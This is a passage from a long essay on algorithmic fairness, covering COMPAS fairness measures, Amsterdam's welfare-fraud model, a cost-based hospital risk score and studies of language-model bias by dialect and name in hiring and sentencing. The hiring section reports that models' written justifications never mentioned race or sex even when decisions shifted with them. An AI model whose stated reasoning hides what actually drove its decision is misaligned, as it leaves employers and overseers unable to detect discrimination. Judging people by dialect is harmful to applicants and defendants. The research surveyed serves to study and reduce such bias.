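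Lazar and Stone ask whether poor performance is avoidable, so their view of COMPAS differs from ProPublica's. By one common measure of accuracy, COMPAS ranked about 62 per cent of pairs of defendants correctly, whether they were Black or white, so it doesn't obviously violate their principle on grounds of race. The county's treatment of women might violate it, if the separate test would have predicted women's behaviour better without making men worse off.

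David Gray Grant defends a revised version of equal error rates, and denies that Hedden's algorithm fails it. Under the usual measure, the four people in room B whose coins are labelled 0.6 but land tails are false positives. Grant counts a prediction as an error only if it misjudged the person's actual risk at the time. These four people did have a 60 per cent chance of heads, so the algorithm made no error about them, or about anyone else in either room.

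Real defendants don't carry labels, and Grant thinks the mistakes about them are unlikely to be spread evenly across groups. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people from disadvantaged groups often lack the features that predict good outcomes. Someone from a poor neighbourhood who is very unlikely to reoffend will find it hard to prove that, because on paper she resembles people who do. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". Eidelson made a similar point about reliable Black borrowers. The revised measure is hard to apply in practice because nobody can observe a defendant's true risk, only what she later did. So we can't tell from ProPublica's table how many mistakes of this kind COMPAS made.

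### What unequal errors can reveal

Robert Long rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Long thinks that a court should instead give the same weight to the risk and harm of mistakes for each group when it sets its cutoff for detention. If wrongly releasing a defendant is as bad as wrongly detaining one, the court should detain people whose risk is above 50 per cent. If a wrongful detention is twice as bad, the cutoff rises to 2/(2 + 1), or about 67 per cent. The calculation can justify different cutoffs for different groups. If poor defendants would lose their jobs and homes because of a month in jail, and richer ones would lose only the month, the court should require a higher risk before it detains the poor ones.

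Estimates of these costs vary widely. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as costly as a false alarm. By the same calculation, a court that accepted the lower figure would detain anyone with a risk above 28 per cent, and one that accepted 15 would detain anyone with a risk above about 6 per cent. Few people would think it right to jail someone with a 93 per cent chance of not reoffending, which may be a reason to doubt that these figures give enough weight to liberty.

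Hellman compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. COMPAS wrongly flagged about three Black defendants for every two Black reoffenders it missed, but only about three white defendants for every four white reoffenders it missed. Hellman treats this difference as a reason to investigate whether somebody minds jailing harmless Black people less than jailing harmless white people. She doesn't treat it as proof, because different base rates can produce it even when everyone faces the same cutoff. A group with more people above the cutoff will have more false positives and fewer false negatives. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King also connect this ratio with caring equally about each group, and they too regard a difference as rebuttable evidence.

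Benjamin Eva proposes base-rate tracking, a measure that is not among Hedden's eleven. It requires the average scores of two groups to differ by as much as their base rates do. If 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another will reoffend, average scores of 0.6 and 0.2 differ by too much, and averages of 0.4 and 0.4 by too little. Hedden's coin algorithm satisfies this measure because the average label is 0.5 in both rooms, so his example gives no reason to reject it. The measure is also compatible with calibration, because the average score in a strictly calibrated group always equals the base rate.

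It is easier to see why exaggerating a difference between groups is unfair than why hiding one is. Eva finds it intuitively unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when they aren't, but airport staff do this when they screen everybody's bags. Eva's measure also applies to scores, while it is the labels that affect defendants. COMPAS rated 14 per cent more Black defendants as higher risk than reoffended, and 12 per cent fewer white defendants. Even perfectly calibrated scores can have this effect. If everyone in a group has a risk of 55 per cent and the cutoff is 50, a court that uses the labels will treat the whole group as future offenders.

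### Comparing people who are alike

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to end the conflict by comparing matched groups that are alike except for race, instead of all Black defendants with all white defendants. Suppose that, whatever their race, 60 per cent of young defendants with long records reoffend, as do 20 per cent of older defendants with short records. A tool flags everyone of the first type and nobody of the second. If three-quarters of Black defendants and one-quarter of white defendants are of the first type, and the rest are of the second, the false positive rate is 60 per cent for Black defendants and 14 per cent for white defendants. But if we match each Black defendant with a white one of the same age and record, the two groups have equal base rates, predictive values and error rates of both kinds.

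Deciding what to match is hard. If police stop Black people more often, two defendants with equally long records may not have behaved alike, and matching them on their records would hide the difference. Insurance auditors face the same choice when they decide whether to accept trade or postcode as a legitimate factor. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would add that two people can't differ only in race if race partly consists of the facts used to match them.

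ProPublica similarly used a regression to adjust for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending. It reported that Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to be rated as higher risk. This might mean that COMPAS penalised Black defendants through proxies for race, such as housing or friends' arrests. It might also mean that these factors help to predict crime and that the reporters had no data on them. Neither the regression nor the measures of fairness can show which explanation is right.

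### What the measures can track, and what they miss

None of the measures is a definition of fairness, but each can serve as a sign of some particular wrong:

| Measure | Moral concern it could track |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Patterned inequality, if being flagged costs people jobs or homes |
| Calibration and equal predictive value | Misjudging people because the same score is weaker evidence in their group |
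| Equal false positive rates | Harm to people who would have done nothing wrong |
| Equal false negative rates | Leniency towards offenders from one group, and the safety of those around them |
| Ratio of false positives to false negatives | Disrespect, if someone discounts what errors cost one group |
| Base-rate tracking | Exaggerated beliefs about how groups differ |
| Avoidable gaps in accuracy | Neglect of groups that have already suffered injustice |

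The concern about false positives depends on how the court uses the score. If the court offered flagged defendants help with housing instead of detaining them, a high false positive rate would mean that more people got help they didn't strictly need, and the complaint might come from reoffenders who weren't flagged.

No measure in the table can detect a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues pointed out that different causes can produce the same statistics. If a tool used a list of postcodes that happened to pick out the same defendants as their criminal records did, every figure would stay the same. A tool can also meet a fairness measure while relying on proxies. For example, a developer could balance a penalty for living in a mostly Black district with a penalty for some hobby common among white defendants until the error rates matched.

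Using race can even help make a score calibrated. A score based only on race, which gave 0.51 to each Black defendant in ProPublica's data and 0.39 to each white one, would be perfectly calibrated within both groups. Hedden considers a version of the coin example in which the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has a coin with a 0.3 chance. Only scores that depend on the room are then calibrated. Hedden would be inclined to give up a rule against using group membership rather than give up calibration. Someone who thinks that defendants have a right not to be jailed on the basis of their race will probably make the opposite choice.

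The measures also assess only the tool's scores, not what judges do with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Alex Albright, who found that judges departed from a bail tool's recommendations more often for Black defendants, by demanding cash bail when the tool had not recommended it. Equal error rates in the tool would not have made those decisions equal. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether the use of COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. The state would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not committed. Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, regards the measures as diagnostics that may alert people to discrimination, and thinks developers should never treat them as targets.

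Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, suggests changing what happens before and after the prediction. A city can reduce the inequalities that give groups different base rates, and a court can reduce the harm it does to the people it flags. Chouldechova's analysis of penalties supports the second idea. If a flag means 30 extra days in jail, and the false positive rates are 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants, Black defendants who would not have reoffended spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than their white counterparts. If a flag means three extra days, the difference falls to 0.64 days with the same score. Such changes make the conflict between the measures matter less, though the measures remain incompatible.

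### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

After the childcare benefit scandal, the city of Amsterdam tried to design a welfare-fraud model that would meet chosen measures of fairness from the start. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025. The model, Smart Check, was meant to select welfare applications for closer investigation. Its developers trained it on earlier investigations and left nationality and sex out of the inputs, but the first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others.

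An unfounded investigation burdens someone who needs money to live on, so the developers focused on how wrongful flags were distributed across groups. They reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less during training. In tests on existing data, this largely removed the gap between groups in wrongful flags.

When the city tried Smart Check on new applications in 2023, the bias reversed. The system wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than people of other nationalities, and women more often than men. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

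The developers had equalised the errors for people whom officials had investigated in the past, but new applicants may not resemble those people. Chouldechova's identity implies that error rates can change if the base rates or the mix of applicants change, even if the model stays the same. The result for women also fits Hu's warning that equality between the groups one checks does not guarantee equality between other groups. An advisory council of welfare recipients had opposed the project before the pilot began, and distributing errors more evenly would not have settled whether the city should score applicants for suspicion at all.

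## The health programme that predicted cost instead of need

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute checked the score against the same court records. This check works only if the records are equally reliable for every group, because a model can match skewed records closely and still misjudge people. In 2019, researchers found this problem in a score that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care.

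A "high-risk care management" programme gives patients with complex health needs a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the people who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year in the United States. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified the product in the study as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. A high score helps the patient here, so patients have reason to complain when their scores are too low.

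### Sicker at the same score

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. All the patients were insured, and the model did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider the rest of the top 45 per cent.

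At the cutoff for the top 3 per cent, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26 per cent. In tests, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

To estimate how many places Black patients were losing, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until the next pair were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group above the cutoff from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A working model would probably not reach that figure, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict, and never moved a sick white patient up from below the cutoff. The researchers also trained two models in the same way, and the top group was 26.7 per cent Black when the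 model predicted active chronic conditions and 14.1 per cent Black when it predicted total cost.

### Spending as a stand-in for need

The developer had trained the commercial model to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, so they had to be sicker to get the same score.

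Insurance doesn't guarantee that a sick person gets treatment. Distance, lack of transport and the demands of a job can keep poor patients away from doctors, and Black patients are more often poor. Some Black patients also trust doctors less, or see doctors who underestimate their pain. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The hospital's Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they were often treated late.

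In an invented example of six patients, each Black patient costs as much as a white patient with two fewer conditions. A score that predicted cost accurately would therefore rate the two patients the same, even though the Black patient is sicker.

| Patient | Race | Chronic conditions | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen | White | 4 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Grace | Black | 6 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
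| Henry | White | 3 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Isaac | Black | 5 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Laura | White | 2 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Nathan | Black | 4 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

If the programme has two places, they go to Ellen and Grace, although Isaac is sicker than Ellen. Yet the score is calibrated by race, makes no errors in predicting cost and selects one in three patients from each group. It satisfies all the main measures from the COMPAS dispute when judged against cost.

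Cost is a different kind of proxy from postcodes and women's colleges. Those stand in for a protected trait, whereas cost stands in for the outcome the hospital cares about. Some gap between a proxy and the outcome is normal. A law school, for example, wants students with legal ability but has to rely on an admissions test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this gap measurement error and describes it as especially worrying when it is skewed, meaning larger for one group than for another.

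When the target variable is skewed, extra inputs can make a model worse at identifying need. Suppose the developer fits a straight line to the table using only the number of conditions. The model then predicts $6,800 for Isaac and $6,000 for Ellen, so Isaac gets the place. If the developer adds past spending, the model can predict that Isaac will cost less than Ellen, and he loses the place again. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* re-examines the care programme, focusing on the effect of extra inputs.

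### What the developer changed

The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then tested a version that kept the same inputs and training process but predicted an index of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. The paper reports only a test of this version, though Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to bring such improvements into a later release.

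New York regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using the product unless it could show that the product didn't discriminate. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes their letter, in which they called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not". The company answered that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*.

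That is true, and for some purposes it would be a good defence. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays private insurers more for members likely to cost more. As *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* explains, the payment formula predicts spending, which is what the government needs to know. Hospitals also ran their care programmes at least partly to save money. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so total cost was a questionable target even for this purpose. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict only the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, the patients it ranked highest were 21 per cent Black.

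The health model was better than the cost model at finding the sickest patients, but worse at finding the most expensive ones. The 3 per cent of patients it ranked highest accounted for 14.8 per cent of active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5 per cent for the top 3 per cent in the cost model. They accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending, compared with 16.5 per cent in the cost model.

Doctors did little to correct the score. The patients who enrolled were 19.2 per cent Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if patients had been chosen at random from people with similar scores. Choosing the people predicted to have the most health conditions at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9 per cent.

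### Later audits

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the case using artificial records that the original researchers had released to imitate the real ones. They converted the score into a predicted number of conditions and compared patients with similar medical histories. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, close to the actual average of 1.36. But the predictions were 0.78 conditions too low for a group of very sick patients who made up a third of the records, and too high for healthier patients.

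The score disadvantaged Black patients in two ways. About 49 per cent of their records were in the very sick group, compared with 33 per cent of white patients' records, so an error affecting the whole group affected Black patients more often. Within the group, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'. Raising the scores of all very sick patients equally would not close this second gap. Training a model on health instead of cost removed most of both problems.

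Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the original researchers, said it was inconceivable that other companies' algorithms didn't have the same problem. But Milliman, which sells risk scores based on diagnoses, tested two of its models on Medicare patients in 2020 and found no sign of racial bias. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, audited a model at UC Davis Health in California that predicts hospital stays and emergency visits. Its predictions were too low for Black, Hispanic and Asian American patients relative to white patients, and for people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Avoiding cost as a target was therefore not enough, because the model predicted even its intended outcome less accurately for some groups.

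Diagnoses can be skewed as well. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, warn that a diabetes model trained only on doctors' diagnoses could underestimate the risk in groups with less access to care. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared British medical records with blood tests that a research project had given to all its participants. Of the people whose results were in the range for anaemia, 62 per cent had no record of the condition, compared with 19 per cent for diabetes. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found about a quarter fewer of these unrecorded cases than models trained on the blood tests.

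Doctors recognised anaemia more often in the most deprived participants and in non-white participants, even allowing for severity. A developer who corrected the anaemia records on the usual assumption that they miss poor and non-white patients most often would have made them worse.

### When a bad target wrongs someone

Every target variable contains errors, and many of them do not wrong anyone. If a computer fault deleted insurance claims at random, some sick patients would miss out on a place in the programme, but no group could claim that it had been treated unfairly. The errors in cost are different because they fall more heavily on Black patients.

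An uneven error alone doesn't explain what was wrong. Modenesi and colleagues found that a model trained on cost overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, while the gap between Black and white patients was about 0.6. If only the size of the gap mattered, men would have a stronger complaint than Black patients. A sick man who loses his place to a healthier woman does have a complaint, but if women use more care for reasons unrelated to chronic illness, his complaint isn't about earlier mistreatment.

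Suppose Isaac's costs are low because his doctor dismissed his pain and never sent him to a specialist. The programme then treats the missing care as a sign that he needs less of it. Hellman's principle against compounding injustice applies directly, and Isaac has a stronger case than Darnell, the mortgage applicant, because Darnell's low income does make it harder for him to repay, whereas Isaac's low spending doesn't make him healthier. Even Eidelson, who doubts that compounding is a separate wrong, could accept Isaac's complaint, because the hospital set out to help the sickest patients and gave his place to someone healthier.

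The programme has limited places, so correcting the target takes Ellen's place away, as in Thomsen's musical chairs. The correction probably still reduces total harm if sicker patients benefit more from the programme, as hospitals assume when they run it.

It also matters whether the designer could have found the error. Researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients received less care than white patients with the same needs. A hospital could have compared scores with diagnoses from its own files. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a test that can identify the less biased target from only 1,024 patients' records. The missed cases of anaemia were much harder to find, because someone had to test the blood of patients whose doctors had seen no reason to test it. Under *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical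 AI before hospitals use it, auditors should use a measure of need that doesn't depend on the training target or the model's inputs. Without one, they can report a possible problem but can't pass or fail the model.

A designer who could not have found an error is not to blame for it, but Isaac still goes without a nurse. This case fits Scanlon's distinction between whether an act is permissible and whether the person who did it is to blame. Whether the error could have been avoided matters more on Lazar and Stone's principle. On that principle, the cost score became much harder to defend once a new prediction target had removed 84 per cent of the excess.

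### Arrest as a record of crime

Courts have a similar problem because the police record arrests rather than crime itself, and arrests depend on where officers patrol and whom they stop as well as on who breaks the law. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that policing tends to target poorer neighbourhoods, which skews American crime data against Black people.

Suppose 40 per cent of the people released in group A reoffend and 30 per cent in group B. Police catch 60 per cent of the reoffenders in A but 40 per cent in B, so the records show reoffending rates of 24 and 12 per cent. A model trained on these records will rate group A as twice as risky as group B, though its real risk is only a third higher. If the model is calibrated for arrests, an auditor who uses the same records will find nothing wrong. The figures on both sides of the COMPAS dispute had this weakness, because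 they counted an offender who was never charged as someone who did not reoffend.

The legal scholar Sandra Mayson describes the problem as "bias in, bias out". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mayson and others object to using arrest records in risk scores. One alternative is to count only arrests for violent crime, which seem to depend less on how heavily the police patrol an area. Developers would have fewer cases to learn from, but a court that detains people mainly to prevent violence may prefer that target anyway. It is harder to check whether the new target is less skewed, because courts have no measure of undetected crime comparable to a blood test for illness.

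Even with a perfect record of crime, the model would still correctly rate group A as riskier, at 40 per cent against 30. If poverty or past injustice explains the difference, the objections from the mortgage case still apply, even with a better target. In the health programme, an accurate target helped Black patients, because they were sicker and the score decided who got help. In a court, the group with the higher rate would be detained more often.

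## Language models that judge people by dialect and name

A lender worried about proxies can check its model's inputs one by one. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* describes how lenders often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists and remove those that reveal too much about race or sex. A language model, by contrast, has no fixed list of variables. Its developers train it to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and it can then answer questions about any text, including a job application. Deleting a variable wouldn't remove race from the application, because the applicant's name, grammar and spelling may all indicate it.

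### The same content in two dialects

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether language models judge people by it. They adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers replaced the recordings with 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet about bad dreams ends "cus they be feelin too real", and its translation ends "because they feel too real". The researchers also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, since speakers of different dialects often write about different things, and the results were similar.

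The tests covered twelve versions of five models: GPT2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT3.5 and GPT4. The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with a given adjective. They never mentioned race. For the matched tweets, the score for an adjective x is

association(x) = average over all pairs of log [ P(x | dialect version) / P(x | standard version) ]

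If "lazy" is twice as likely after the dialect version of every tweet, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference on average.

The adjectives came from a series of studies, starting in 1933, in which Americans chose the words they thought best described Black people. The models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any those studies had recorded, and most resembled the answers from 1933. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the top five adjectives for each model. GPT4's adjectives for the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt described the person as Black, without any dialect, they were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues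 call the first kind of association covert and the second overt.

They then replaced the adjectives with occupations. The models were less likely to link speakers of African American English with any job, and the jobs they did link with them had less prestige. Cook, soldier and guard were among the jobs most associated with the dialect, while psychologist, professor and economist were among the least.

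In a simulated trial, the models had to convict or acquit someone of an unspecified crime, with one of the tweets as the defendant's only statement. They convicted in 68.7 per cent of cases when the statement was in African American English and in 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. In another test, they had to choose between life in prison and death for a defendant who had committed first-degree murder. They chose death in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English.

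Hofmann and colleagues gave the models no evidence except a tweet, such as one about bad dreams, so that only the dialect could explain a difference. A real court would have other evidence, so the figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its likely size in a real case. The models might also have been responding to nonstandard writing in general. To check this, the researchers tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random noise. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could explain the results.

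### What human feedback changed

After a language model's initial training, companies usually have people compare or rate its answers, then train it further to give more of the kind they prefer. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT3, which had no training on human feedback, with its successor GPT3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives the models overtly associated with Black people rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of those they associated with African American English went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

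This comparison covers only one pair of models and nine prompts, so it can't rule out a modest improvement in the covert associations. But the contrast is large, and Hofmann and colleagues plausibly suggest that developers know about open racism and filter it out, while the usual feedback data contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. Larger models were better than smaller ones at processing African American English and showed less overt prejudice, but they showed more covert prejudice.

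### Dialect in newer models

All of these models are now old, but the gap has persisted in later ones. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about people who introduced themselves in short texts. In one experiment only the name changed, and in the other only the dialect. The table gives the average difference in "yes" answers, in percentage points:

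| Question | Black name instead of white name | African American English instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person hireable? | +3 | −31 |
| Self-disciplined? | −6 | −15 |
| An educated speaker? | −2 | −69 |
| Is the tone professional? | −1 | −77 |

All 19 models rated writers of the dialect less hireable, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. All 19 also rated people with Black names slightly more hireable, though this difference was not significant in any single model. An auditor who checked only how names affected hireability would have found no bias against Black applicants, or even a small bias in their favour. Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to test for, since anyone can swap "Emily" for "Lakisha" and compare the answers.

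The very large gap in "professional tone" is weaker evidence of prejudice than it looks. Most employers would call the dialect informal in a job application, and a model that applies that convention is describing it accurately, however unfair the convention is. The gap in hireability and an 18-point gap in whether the writer seemed intelligent are harder to defend, since the two versions had the same content. However, the dialect experiment used only 15 introductions, and Törnberg did not compare the dialect with informal standard English.

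Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested three newer models on Hofmann's matched tweets: Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. When the models rated each tweet separately on traits such as intelligence and politeness, most of the gaps were small or moderate. The gaps grew when the models rated both versions of a tweet side by side, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Ranking job applicants against each other is closer to the second set-up.

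Telling the models which dialect they were reading often widened the gaps further. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann's result, in which overt prejudice was weaker. But the tests differ. Hofmann's overt prompts named a race and contained no dialect, while Kondapally's named the dialect and also showed it. Both results could be right if developers have taught models to speak well of Black people but have taught them nothing about dialect.

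Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) ran a much smaller test in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, asking models whether the writer of a sentence was a janitor or a software engineer. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of 15 sentences in African American English, but for only about half of the standard versions. Two smaller models showed little or no difference on this question. Across all the study's questions, asking Claude Haiku to check step by step whether it was reacting to content or grammar reduced the bias, and having other copies of a model criticise and revise each answer reduced it in all three models.

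These tests show that dialect prejudice persisted through several generations of models, even after a well-publicised paper about it. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the tests don't show whether the latest models still have it.

### Hiring with realistic details

Employers already use language models to screen job applicants, and rejected applicants have sued over hiring software. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that simple instructions not to discriminate stopped preventing racial and gender gaps when the prompt looked more like a real hiring task. Earlier tests had suggested that such instructions were enough.

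Researchers gave models real résumés under names that signalled a Black or white man or woman, told them not to be biased, and asked whether to offer an interview. In this simple version, the gaps in interview rates by race and gender were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. They did not usually include a detailed job description. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. With details about Meta, for example, the racial gap for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

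Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or sex in any justification. They looked most closely at the 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and there too the reasoning mentioned only neutral factors. An employer who reads the explanations to check for discrimination would therefore miss it. Similarly, a manager with an implicit bias may sincerely report having thought only about qualifications.

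Deleting the names did not solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Open models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown and Emory.

Karvonen and Marks then changed the models from the inside. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference. This gives a direction, u, along which the two groups differ. Each new activation v has some position along that direction, and the edit moves it to the midpoint, b, between the two groups:

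edited v = v − (v·u − b)·u

Suppose the average position is 5 for Black candidates and 1 for white ones, so the midpoint is 3. The method moves a candidate at 4.6 and another at 1.2 to 3 and leaves everything else about them the same. The researchers did this at every layer, for sex as well as race. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could apply it only to open models, and most employers who buy a commercial service cannot use it.

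### Audits that disagree

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models about 24,000 pairs of identical applications under Black and white names. GPT-3.5, from 2023, had a callback rate 2.1 percentage points higher for white candidates than for Black ones, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that a large field experiment had found among human recruiters. The newer models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names by up to 3 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant racial or gender gap. Gao and colleagues think that developers first overcorrected the old bias and then came closer to neutrality, but they didn't test how the models' training had caused the change.

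By contrast, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that salary estimates favoured men. The researchers made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models what the candidate should earn. Every model's average estimate was 1 to 3 per cent higher for the male version. But besides changing names and pronouns, the researchers described the men as "decisive" and the women as "empathetic", as people often do. Much of the gap came from these adjectives. When both versions used the same descriptions, being male still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

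A model could invite more women to interviews and still suggest paying them less, so these results don't have to conflict. But audits have found opposite biases even in a single model, GPT-3.5. It favoured men in the tests by Gao and Keita, whereas an earlier benchmark called JobFair found it biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which describes that benchmark, suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job advertisement.

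The effects of race and sex also aren't simply additive. Keita and colleagues cite a study by Jiafu An and co-authors in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that one model gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. An employer can't infer much about its own system from any of these averages, so it would have to test the model it uses with its own prompt and kind of applicants.

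### Race inside the model

The college experiment didn't state anyone's race, but the models seem to have inferred it and acted on it. The researchers had found the direction for race using texts unrelated to these colleges. Removing it nearly eliminated the preference for Howard and Morehouse, so the models were probably not just responding to the colleges' location or prestige. There is no comparable evidence on whether Amazon's recruiting tool used verbs such as "executed" as signs of sex.

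Whether a language model registers a candidate's race matters for whether its discrimination is direct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who discriminates indirectly does not represent the victim as having the trait in question. A model that registers a candidate as white and is then less likely to invite him looks more like a manager with an implicit bias, who discriminates directly. This would be so even if the model were wrong about his race. An employer who fires someone for being a woman commits sex discrimination even if that person is not a woman. Similarly, a white graduate of Howard University could gain or lose because a model mistakenly inferred that he was Black.

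A representation of race doesn't give a model motives, so this changes nothing on the motivational reading of "because". But it suggests that the causal reading could be limited to cases where a trait affects a decision through a representation of that trait. Thomsen classifies models by the features they use, so on that view the answer depends on whether a feature the model infers counts as one it uses. I think it should, because otherwise a company could turn direct discrimination into indirect discrimination by deleting a column that its model can reconstruct.

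The direction may still not represent race. It is an average difference between two sets of texts, so it will pick up whatever else distinguishes them. Names also convey something about education and income, so an edit that removes "race" may remove some of that too. Gabrielle Johnson holds that a feature represents a group only if it depends in the right way on discrimination against that group. On her view, deciding whether the direction represents race requires knowing how it arose in training as well as what it correlates with.

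The dialect results are harder to classify. If the models had inferred that a writer was Black and then applied what they associate with Black people, GPT4 should have called speakers of the dialect "brilliant" and "ambitious", but it did the opposite. The prejudice may therefore be tied directly to the dialect and not depend on the representation that the word "Black" activates. Applying the edit to Hofmann's tweets would test this. If the penalty disappeared, it would depend on race in the same way as the college preference. If it remained, the discrimination might count as indirect on the test above, even though the stereotypes match what white Americans said about Black people in 1933. That would be a good reason not to treat indirect discrimination as less wrong than direct discrimination.

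### When the bias favours Black and female candidates

Most of the gaps in recent hiring tests favour groups that employers have long treated badly. Suppose a model invites 41 per cent of candidates to interview when they have Black names and 30 per cent when the same candidates have white names. Then 1,000 white applicants would get 110 fewer interviews than if they had Black names. Whether the model discriminates against them depends on which traits count as grounds for discrimination.

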